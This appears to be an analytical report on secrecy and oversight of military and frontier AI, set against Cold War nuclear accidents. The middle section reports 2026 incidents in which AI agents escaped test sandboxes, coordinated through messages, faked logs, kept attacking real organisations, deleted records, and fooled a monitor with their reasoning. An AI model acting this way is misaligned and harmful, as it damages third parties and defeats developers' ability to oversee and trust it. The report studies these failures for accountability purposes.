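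Editors had good reasons to cooperate. Most supported the war, they were dealing with a fellow journalist, and they expected the restrictions to end with the fighting, as they did in August 1945. The arrangement kept the bomb secret from American readers better than from the Soviet Union, which had spies inside the project. A lack of published research could also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a weapon.

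A voluntary code for military AI would be harder to run because the rivalry with China has no obvious end date and a foreign website can publish what American editors hold back. In Britain, a committee of officials and journalists advises editors, even in peacetime, against publishing certain defense secrets, though editors are free to ignore the advice. A similar committee could ask a newspaper to leave out how an AI model attacked a network but let it report that the model had escaped. This would depend on the officials not using the committee to hide their own mistakes.

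### Leak prosecutions

Prosecutors usually charge leakers under the Espionage Act of 1917. Samuel Morison, a Navy intelligence analyst, was the first person convicted under it for giving secrets to the press. In 1984 he sent a British magazine, Jane's Defence Weekly, three satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier under construction. Morison argued that Congress had meant the Act for spies, but in March 1985 the trial court refused to limit it to "the classic espionage" setting, according to court filings collected by the Knight Institute, a free speech center at Columbia University. Morison received a two-year sentence, and an appeals court upheld his conviction. President Clinton pardoned him in 2001.

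In a typical leak case, prosecutors must show that the defendant had reason to believe the information could harm the United States or help another country. They don't have to show that the defendant wanted either result, and public benefit is not a defense. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, gave a reporter documents about American drone strikes. One indicated that nearly nine in ten people killed during five months of an operation in Afghanistan were not the intended targets. Hale pleaded guilty and received a 45-month sentence in 2021.

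Canada's secrecy law has a narrow public-interest defense. It protects certain officials who reveal a crime by someone acting for the government, if the public interest in disclosure outweighs the interest in secrecy. They must first have reported the crime through official channels, unless they had to act at once to prevent death or serious injury. The defense might protect an engineer who revealed that managers had broken the law to hide an AI accident, but it would not protect one who revealed a reckless, lawful test.

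The American government has also prosecuted a publisher. In 2019 it charged Julian Assange with 17 counts under the Espionage Act for obtaining and publishing military and diplomatic documents that Chelsea Manning, an Army analyst, had leaked to WikiLeaks. Some counts concerned publication alone, and prosecutors said he had endangered informants by revealing their names. Assange pleaded guilty to one conspiracy count in June 2024 and went free after five years in a British prison. Because of the plea, no court decided whether the First Amendment protects publishing secrets that someone else stole. A newspaper that wins the right to publish may therefore still face prosecution afterward, though the government has never convicted a traditional news organization for publishing secrets.

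### Pressure on defense reporters

In April 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi withdrew a policy that had largely stopped prosecutors from seizing journalists' records in leak investigations. In January 2026, FBI agents searched the Virginia home of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter, and took her phone, laptops and a smartwatch. They were investigating a government contractor accused of keeping classified documents, and told her she was not a target. The devices held messages with many federal employees who had nothing to do with the case. The following month, a magistrate judge decided that the court would search the devices itself rather than let the government do it.

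From October 2025, the Pentagon required reporters with press badges to sign an acknowledgment that officials could treat them as a security risk for seeking information not authorized for release, even if it was unclassified. Nearly every major news organization, including Fox News, gave up its badges instead of signing. The New York Times sued over the restrictions. In July 2026, a divided appeals court let the Pentagon enforce a further rule that reporters must have an escort anywhere in the building (CBS News, *Appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for reporters*). The Times called the decision an interim one and said it would keep fighting the case (Singh, 2026, *US appeals court keeps in place Pentagon’s escort policy for journalists*).

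These measures can expose a reporter's sources, although none is a prior restraint and a reporter can cover the military without a badge. An escort can see which officials a reporter talks to, and a seized phone can identify sources the investigators were not looking for. An engineer with doubts about a military AI model would have to consider both risks before contacting a journalist.

### The Pentagon's AI contracts

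Journalists can sometimes get documents without a leak. The Freedom of Information Act applies to federal agencies but not to private companies, so anyone may request the paperwork when an AI developer sells a model to the Pentagon, and may sue if officials refuse. The public has no right to see the developer's contract with a bank.

The Intercept reported on the military's agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with help from a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Its article, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), draws on more than 400 pages about those agreements. In July 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI had signed agreements of the same size as Anthropic's.

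The companies had promised much more than access to their models. They would brief officials on what future models might do and comment on the military's AI strategy. The Pentagon could brief them on its missions and threats. Google would also tell the Pentagon how America's adversaries used AI. An amendment dated February 27, 2026 allowed OpenAI to place its engineers with military units, including the combatant commands that run operations. Companies often make such arrangements with large customers, but the public announcements in 2025 had hardly mentioned them.

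All four companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own upcoming models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that independent experts should assess the risks. Her objection is strong if the Pentagon relies on the forecasts alone. The forecasts may still be useful, because developers know things about their models that nobody else does. In court, a written forecast might also help show whether a developer had given the warnings that the government contractor defense requires.

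The government blacked out many of the passages that would show how anyone supervises the work. OpenAI's February amendment has a section called "System Oversight", but officials redacted all of it. The released documents on Google and xAI contain no such section, though the government had yet to hand over their agreements for classified networks. Officials also redacted the descriptions of new products the Pentagon had added to the contracts, citing both military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Contracted work can be harder to examine than purely governmental work in one respect, because the company's trade secrets give officials a second reason to withhold records.

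The Intercept published its findings on September 8, 2026, nearly 14 months after the companies signed the original agreements and more than six months after OpenAI's amendment. By then the military was using the tools on classified networks. A lawsuit that takes this long can inform the next negotiation or a congressional hearing, but is too late to influence the decision to deploy a model.

### The disputed clause on refusals

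The Pentagon's request for "minimal refusal rates" appears in one of the released documents, an updated OpenAI contract labelled P00003. OpenAI told Biddle that the document was an early draft, that the company had rejected the wording and that the final contract does not include it. The Pentagon also denied that the two sides had agreed to the clause.

The evidence is mixed on whether the document with the clause was the signed contract or a draft. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A separate paper shows that OpenAI and the government agreed on February 6 to an expanded version of P00003. The government's lawyer confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said that the Pentagon needed more time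 to investigate.

The document is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refused, since OpenAI attributes the wording to the department, but it does not show that OpenAI agreed. The government could settle whether OpenAI did by releasing the signed page, which would reveal no military capability if the clause is absent. Until then, outsiders have to choose between a document that the government released in a lawsuit and the denials of both parties to the contract.

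### Other records suits

Other groups have also sued for records. The ACLU's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2024) seeks records on how the National Security Agency uses AI and how this affects Americans' rights. Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026) announces a suit on behalf of The War Horse, a nonprofit news organization, for records on senior officers' use of generative AI. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that an ethics watchdog sued for records on what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models.

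Records requests work only if the records exist. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University's law school, questions whether the Pentagon has the data to monitor the AI systems it buys, because many are proprietary. The suppliers may know even less about how the military uses their models. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the American command responsible for the Middle East had used Anthropic's models in its bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. According to The Intercept, Bloomberg News later asked Dario Amodei whether the models had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he said he did not know.

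### What has to stay secret after an accident

The case for keeping some information about military AI secret is strong. Nobody can take back a published attack method, and unlike with a bomb design, people may be able to use it without a factory. An intelligence service can also learn secrets by combining details that look harmless separately. Officials who know about other programs may see a danger that a reporter cannot, and they may be unable to explain it without revealing more.

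But some facts about an accident are more dangerous than others. Suppose again that an escaped government model has wiped the freight company's servers.

| Fact | Why outsiders need it | What an adversary gains |
|---|---|---|
| A government model did the damage | The freight company learns whom to hold responsible | Confirmation that the program exists |
| Staff had left the test network connected to the internet | Congress can ask who broke the rules, and other laboratories can check their own networks | Very little once staff have disconnected it |
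| The model had tried to escape in earlier tests | It shows whether officials ignored a warning | A rough idea of what the model can do |
| The software flaw the model used | Other owners of the software can protect themselves | A way into every system that still has the flaw |
| The model's weights and attack code | Independent experts can test it | A working weapon |

The government should keep the weights and attack code secret. It should tell the software's maker about the flaw immediately and tell the public after a fix is available. Security researchers already do something similar by giving a company a fixed period, often 90 days, to fix a flaw before they publish it.

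Officials would object most to confirming that the program exists. Confirming it could be a serious problem if the model had damaged servers in a hostile country, whose government might mistake the accident for an attack. The objection is weaker if the victim is an American freight company, because foreign governments already assume that the United States is building such models, and the Pentagon has announced that it buys them. A short delay might be justified while engineers made sure the model was no longer running anywhere, but not the half century that the families of the B-29 victims waited.

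Warren's distinction between policy and technical detail is helpful here, but it can fail when officials insist that the accident was a freak event and that the model is now safe, because outsiders may need technical evidence to challenge them. A reporter could publish how many times the model had tried to escape in testing without explaining how it did so. But an independent expert with a clearance would have to test the model itself to judge whether the repair worked.

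A court would probably refuse to stop a newspaper from reporting the accident, the open connection or the earlier escape attempts. It might well stop the newspaper from describing an unrepaired flaw in software that hospitals use, because publication could cause immediate harm. The engineer who supplied classified records of any of these facts could be prosecuted, even for records of the open connection, which would help an adversary least.

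## The 2026 testing break-ins, AI safety laws and outside evaluators

In July 2026, a real business had an accident much like the freight company's. AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test network and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' models. By September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had also acknowledged that their models had entered real organizations' systems during security tests. Most of the chatbot lawsuits concern finished products, so these break-ins are better evidence of whether outside checks reach the development of frontier AI.

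### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's test asked AI agents, copies of a model working on their own, to exploit software flaws and retrieve hidden answers. The company had turned off the safeguards it uses for customers to measure everything the models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the damage to a research model that the company never meant to release. The agents found a way onto the internet, left each other messages on an internal server, and searched other companies' systems for the answers. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found the messages and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack did not improve their scores. Most already had the answers but wrongly believed that the test also checked how they had found them.

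Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16, without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, its staff connected it to the intrusion the next day, and the company disclosed its part on July 21. By the time OpenAI noticed, someone had already alerted the FBI, according to a Reuters report cited in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

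In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its own security team had discovered the activity. Five weeks later, the company added that one of its teams had seen an agent using the message board and reaching the internet in late May. The people who dealt with a server failure in early July did not know what that meant. They repaired the server and restarted the tests, and agents were back on the internet by July 8. OpenAI used monitoring software on much of its other work but not on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore had a warning weeks before the attack, and no outsider was in a position to ask how it was responding.

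### Anthropic's two accounts

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its test runs. The search began on July 23 and turned up three break-ins within a day. Anthropic notified the victims on July 27 and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30. The two organizations it had reached by then had not noticed the break-ins.

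An outside firm, Irregular, had built the tests. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but the machines were connected by mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed during the hour or so it was available. An unreleased research model broke into a third organization's systems but stopped once it concluded that they were real.

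In July, Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than to misbehavior by the models, because Claude had believed it was in a simulation. In September, it took back much of this assessment after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the record with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model generally kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous, and the researchers concluded that the models had dismissed good evidence and acted recklessly. The research model that had stopped may have done so by chance, since it continued in most of the reruns. Anthropic also disclosed in September that Opus 4.7 had deleted some of its victim's records, which it had left out in July.

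The September assessment added a fourth break-in, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. Anthropic found it while collecting records for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was preparing an independent review. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. It deserves credit for looking, because some victims might otherwise never have known about the break-ins. But Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in, and might have taken longer if it had not been preparing records for an outsider.

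In July, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* warned that silence from other developers, including Meta and Google, did not mean they had nothing to report. CNN reported Meta's case in August, and in September The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. According to Mission Local, Reuters also tied OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website.

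### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI locked away the research model and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use software tools in training or testing. After the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

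Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes new software that blocks escape attempts as they happen. The company also asked outside testers to confirm that the test network is sealed before each test, and to tell the model which systems it may attack.

These changes affect how the companies develop models, whereas the safeguards that followed the chatbot lawsuits mostly did not. Pausing training is also expensive for a company racing its competitors. OpenAI had begun tightening its controls by July 21, before state officials demanded answers, so embarrassment and fear of a worse accident probably motivated it more at first than any legal threat. No regulator set the length of the pauses or checked the repairs.

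The fixes are also incomplete. When Anthropic recreated one of the situations in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. One of the company's new monitors would have missed the real Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

### Why California did not require a report

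California's SB 53 is the first American law written for frontier developers. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
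- developers or users lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, results in actual harm;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out this behavior do not count.

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was presumably far below the $1 billion in property loss that the law treats as catastrophic. In August a state official told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

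The fourth category makes that conclusion debatable. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exception for tests may not apply. METR found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control. A stricter regulator could have argued that faking the logs was deception and revealed a greater catastrophic risk. The regulator might have lost, but developers now have reason to expect that California will read the law narrowly.

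The public would have learned little from a report anyway, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the emergency office will publish only anonymized, combined information, starting in 2027. The office does receive some information about unreleased models. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a confidential channel through which large developers regularly submit summaries, which they write themselves, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

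Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. They largely decide what it promises, so a cautious company can be penalized for missing a target that a careless one never set. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. A developer counts as large only if its revenue exceeds $500 million a year, so the penalty for one violation is at most about 0.2% of its annual revenue.

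The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking the law. The first complaint concerned a coding model, and the attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) only that it was committed to enforcing state law. In the second, the group said OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing the risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). California has apparently not yet fined anyone under SB 53, its AI safety law.

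Officials made more use of their general powers after the Hugging Face hack. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation. Fifteen states sent a letter demanding information (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026), and several later cited the incident in lawsuits. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) issued a subpoena. Congressman Greg Casar asked for the agents' logs and, in a follow-up letter, called OpenAI's reply "insufficient" because it did not include them (Office of Rep. Casar). Courts can enforce a subpoena but not a congressman's letter, so Alabama may learn more about the incident than California's reporting rule would have revealed.

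In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill that would have required annual outside audits of leading developers. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI opposed that bill, but in August 2026 it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Its proposal covers conduct that could breach another company's security and expose that company's confidential information. This would include the Hugging Face hack but not an agent that took over part of OpenAI's own research network and went no further. Agents did take over part of that network on July 19, and another developer's agents might do the same without anyone outside knowing. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still listed better reporting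 of serious incidents among the things California needs to arrange.

### New York, Congress and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its final version resembles California's law (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident but no longer requires outside audits. Victims cannot sue under it, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher.

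| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 for general-purpose models, with fines from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reports | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
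| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's shorter deadline would probably not have helped with the Hugging Face break-in. A comparison by the accounting firm KPMG indicates that the state laws define an incident similarly, so a break-in without injuries may not count in New York either.

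A bill in Congress has a similar gap. Two representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23 and named the Hugging Face hack as an example of the danger. It would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on the government's order. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that developers would have to report incidents only when they happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents escaped from a structured test.

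The EU AI Act comes closer to covering such a case. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, secure their models and report serious incidents, which can include serious harm to property. The Act's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, calls for an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. However, the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI could argue that it never planned to put its research model on the market. That argument would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the hack and was not just a research prototype.

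### What the laws exempt for governments

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private firm runs them. It also does not affect the member states' powers over national security. Because the exemption covers only exclusive use, a developer that sells one model to both hospitals and an army still has duties under the Act for the civilian version. A defense ministry that trains a model for its own use has none.

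SB 53 has an exclusion for "Lawful activity of the federal government", and it also does not apply whenever it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a developer and a federal body. If a classified contract forbade the developer to disclose an accident, the contract would override the state's reporting rule. CalMatters (2025) reported a related complaint from critics that the law does not address AI systems governments use to profile people.

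Even without these exclusions, these states' laws would probably not cover a federal laboratory that trained its own model. The laboratory has no revenue that would qualify it as a large developer, and the Constitution generally prevents California or New York from regulating the federal government's own operations.

### If a classified program had run the test

If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a classified laboratory, three federal reporting rules might have applied. None of them clearly covers a model that escapes and damages an outsider's computers, and none requires anyone to notify the outsider. Intelligence agencies must keep the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant intelligence failures, but an agency could decide that an accident in a software test was not significant. The Pentagon must tell the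 defense committees about certain sensitive cyber operations within 48 hours, but that rule concerns operations officials meant to carry out. Contractors must tell the Pentagon within 72 hours about a breach of systems that hold protected defense information.

Hugging Face could still have announced that someone had attacked it. But OpenAI identified the attacker by comparing the announcement with its own records, and officials who did the same could classify what they found. Hugging Face might then have blamed a foreign government. It would have had no reason to sue the laboratory and no way to ask whether the laboratory had fixed the problem.

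Governments do sometimes disclose such accidents. On August 4, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests companies' models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. The institute disclosed the incident within days of Anthropic's first report. But it is a civilian body that regularly publishes its findings, and a military laboratory would have less reason to disclose an accident.

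### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators have produced some of the best information about the break-ins, on terms the companies agreed to. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigate how its agents had behaved. According to Mission Local, the inquiry covered only June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had seen irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. They could explain what the agents did but not why managers had let the tests continue.

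METR's later agreement with Anthropic was broader, giving investigators records from outside the period of the incidents and allowing employees to share confidential information with them. It ran for eight weeks at first, and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR considered necessary.

Both companies have since made more lasting arrangements with outside evaluators. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes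 independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request publication delays.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Both work inside the companies they examine, but a bank examiner's agency can order the bank to stop a dangerous practice, while METR can only object and publish. METR's access also depends on an agreement with the company it examines. Still, permanent evaluators could have asked about OpenAI's May warning that same month. And because METR now works inside both companies, either one would attract attention if it sent METR away.

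An evaluator inside a classified program would be subject to clearance and need-to-know rules, and officials would control what it published. If a company promises only narrow redactions, an evaluator can embarrass the company by complaining that it removed too much. But an evaluator with a clearance might not even be able to describe what officials had removed.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

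The companies are therefore supposed to choose their auditors a month before the standards exist. They will presumably also pay the auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. The accord is voluntary, but the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic showed that the government can hurt a company that refuses its requests. Officials would still have to want strict audits enough to use that power.

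The December and January deadlines apply to companies. The commitments announced so far do not require the Pentagon or an intelligence agency to hire an outside auditor for a model it trains or modifies itself. A company's auditor might not get access to the company's classified work either, because the company cannot grant a security clearance. The June 2 order asks developers to give the government early access to certain new models, but the government has made no comparable offer to let outsiders examine its own models before it uses them.

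## Accidents hidden in the Soviet and American nuclear weapons complexes

Nuclear weapons programs are the best-documented case of what can happen when a government runs dangerous work in secret and does its own inspections. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union and the United States built large plants to make plutonium, a radioactive metal used in bombs. Both governments hid serious releases of radiation from these plants for years, but many of the files are now open.

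### The explosion at Mayak

Mayak, in the southern Ural Mountains, made plutonium for Soviet bombs. Its liquid waste was so radioactive that it heated itself, so the plant kept it in cooled underground tanks. In 1957 one tank's cooling system failed, faulty instruments did not alert the staff, and the waste dried into an explosive mixture of salts. On September 29 it blew up with a force of roughly 70 to 100 tons of TNT. Most of the radioactive material fell near the tank, but about 2 million curies drifted northeast over farmland. (A curie is roughly the radioactivity of one gram of radium.) The accident became known as the Kyshtym disaster, after a nearby town, because Mayak's city did not appear on maps.

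Soviet officials evacuated more than 10,000 people over about two years, mostly without telling them why. A regional newspaper explained the strange colors in the sky as northern lights. The number of deaths is still uncertain. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident* says that Soviet officials later reported none, while Soviet sources quoted in a CIA file spoke of hundreds. The government first admitted the explosion in June 1989, almost 32 years later.

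Western readers had heard of the accident in 1976, when Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in Britain, mentioned it in a magazine article. The head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story as rubbish. Medvedev then found support for it in published Soviet papers on radioactive lakes and wildlife that did not explain where the radioactivity came from.

Informants and aerial photographs had given the CIA a clear picture of the Kyshtym disaster by 1960, according to Rabl's *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957* (2012). A citizens' group obtained some of the agency's reports in 1977 and accused it of hiding the disaster for nearly 20 years, according to NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*. Rabl explains the CIA's silence by saying that publicity might have hurt the new nuclear industry and led people to ask about safety at Hanford, the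 American plutonium plant in Washington state.

That is plausible, but the CIA also had an ordinary reason to keep quiet, since publishing would have shown the Soviets what it could learn from informants and planes. "A clear picture" may also be too strong, because the CIA's internal memo *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* dismisses most of the released reports as exaggerated hearsay. The agency evidently knew that something serious had happened, but perhaps not exactly what.

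American scientists disagreed about the accident for years. Researchers at Oak Ridge, a government laboratory in Tennessee, largely supported Medvedev in 1979. In a later report, researchers at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory favored an explanation based on a series of smaller incidents and rumors. Soviet records opened after the Cold War showed that Medvedev had been much closer to the truth, as *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019) recounts.

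Hanford also stored hot radioactive waste in underground tanks. In 1990, a year after the Soviet admission, Congress ordered the Energy Department to identify any Hanford tanks that might release waste because of rising heat or pressure. Engineers might have started looking much earlier if the CIA had shared what it knew.

### The Green Run

Hanford's operators once released a large amount of radioactivity on purpose. After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, the Air Force wanted to detect the gases given off by Soviet plants and use them to estimate how much plutonium the Soviet Union was making. It practised at Hanford, but pollution controls had cut the plant's emissions so much that airborne instruments could not detect its gases more than two miles away. The Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the weapons program, and General Electric, which operated Hanford,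 therefore agreed to release more gas.

The *ACHRE Report*, by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton appointed in 1994, describes the experiment. In the early hours of December 3, 1949, workers dissolved "green" uranium fuel that had cooled for only 16 days instead of the usual 90 to 100. They did so without the scrubbers that normally removed about 90% of the radioactive iodine. About 8,000 curies of iodine-131 went up the chimney, though Nuclear Monitor's *New documents reveal story behind green run* (1992) put the figure at 11,000.

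The weather did not match the plan, and the cloud hung over the area for several days. Radioactivity on plants reached up to 400 times the level then considered safe for livestock over the long term. Iodine-131 collects in the thyroid, and the planners did not know that children would take in most of it through milk. Hanford's manager judged the risk negligible but wrote that his safety staff would resist a repeat.

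The public learned of the Green Run in 1986, more than 36 years later, when the government released Hanford documents in response to requests. The committee accepted that the Green Run's purpose had to stay secret, because the Soviets could have taken countermeasures. But officials might have been able to warn people of a possible hazard without explaining why they were creating it.

The Green Run released only a small part of the radioactive iodine that Hanford's neighbors breathed and ate. From 1944 to 1947, the plant's ordinary operations released nearly 685,000 curies, about 80 times as much as the Green Run. Officials hid those releases too. In 1946 a Hanford biologist, Karl Herde, posed as an Agriculture Department specialist to visit farms and secretly measure the radioactivity in the animals' thyroids. A federally funded study later found no link between residents' estimated doses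 and thyroid disease. Many residents did not believe the finding, as the committee had predicted.

### The fires at Rocky Flats

Rocky Flats, about 16 miles from Denver, shaped plutonium into the cores of nuclear weapons. Dow Chemical ran it for the AEC. Small pieces of plutonium can catch fire on their own in air, and on September 11, 1957, some did in a sealed work cabinet. The fire burned through the exhaust filters, and contaminated smoke escaped. Officials acknowledged the fire but played down the contamination.

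A similar fire broke out on May 11, 1969, in a building that contained tons of combustible shielding and plastic. Firefighters had to use water, even though water can help start a nuclear chain reaction in plutonium. They stopped the fire before it burned through the roof, which could have spread far more plutonium toward Denver.

Neither fire killed anyone at the time, but people in the area saw the second one and began asking questions. Edward Martell, a chemist at a research center in nearby Boulder, tested soil outside the plant with a colleague and found plutonium. Plant officials said most of it had come from leaking waste drums. The public learned only then, some 12 years after the 1957 fire, how serious the earlier contamination had been. A later state study estimated that the cancer risk to neighbors was small, but its estimates for the 1957 fire are uncertain because the plant had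 few useful measurements of the smoke.

### One agency for output, safety and secrecy

The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission decided how much plutonium the country needed, judged whether its own plants were safe and controlled what the public could know. Managers who slowed production to prevent an accident would miss a target their superiors were watching, but if they took the risk and had an accident, they could often classify it. The Soviet ministry in charge of Mayak had the same combination of powers.

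Officials sometimes rejected safety measures to protect secrecy. During the Second World War, DuPont, which then operated Hanford, proposed a practice evacuation. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, refused because it would have caused "a complete breakdown in the security of the project", as the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments recounts.

Officials also used secrecy to avoid lawsuits. Mark Goodman, who studied the deliberate releases for the committee, wrote in 1996 that the AEC's insurance branch had a formal role in deciding what to declassify, to protect the commission and its officials from liability. People who became ill had to show how much radiation they had received, but the agency they wanted to sue held most of the measurements.

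In 1974 Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, partly because it was both promoting and regulating civilian nuclear power. Civilian reactors got a separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The weapons plants passed to what became the Energy Department, which continued to judge their safety itself.

According to AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995), the committee concluded that the radiation it studied had probably done less damage than the secrecy and dishonesty that followed. This may be right, but it is hard to know how much harm the radiation did because officials took few measurements and hid many of them.

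### Allen v. United States

Between 1951 and 1962, the United States exploded more than 100 atomic bombs in the open air in Nevada. The first victims to sue over the fallout were sheep ranchers, whose animals had died in large numbers in 1953. They lost in 1956. In 1982 the same judge found that government officials had deceived the court by withholding evidence, but an appeals court overturned that finding.

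In *Allen v. United States*, nearly 1,200 people sued the government over about 500 deaths and injuries they blamed on fallout. Judge Bruce Jenkins tried 24 of the claims as test cases. In 1984 he found the government liable on nine, faulting the AEC for measuring fallout poorly and telling the public too little about it. Monson (1985) called the opinion a landmark.

The appeals court reversed all nine awards under the discretionary function exception, which protects policy judgments. Logan (1987), in *Allen v. United States*, reasoned that Congress had told the AEC to protect health but left it to decide how. The plaintiffs could not name a specific safety procedure that test staff were required to follow and had ignored. Logan agreed that the government could probably "have made better plans", but held that this was not enough to make it liable.

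Judge Monroe McKay reluctantly agreed with the result. He listed choices the trial judge had criticized, including a decision not to test milk "in order to avoid arousing public concern". Under Logan's reasoning, the AEC was immune because it had decided against testing. The plaintiffs might have won if the AEC had ordered milk tests and its staff had skipped them.

The same exception defeated claims by uranium miners whom officials had not warned about known dangers, according to ELR's *Begay v. United States* (1985). But it did not stop a suit on behalf of 220 Nevada test site workers, which an appeals court allowed to continue in an opinion by Judge William Norris. That ruling did not establish that the government had been negligent.

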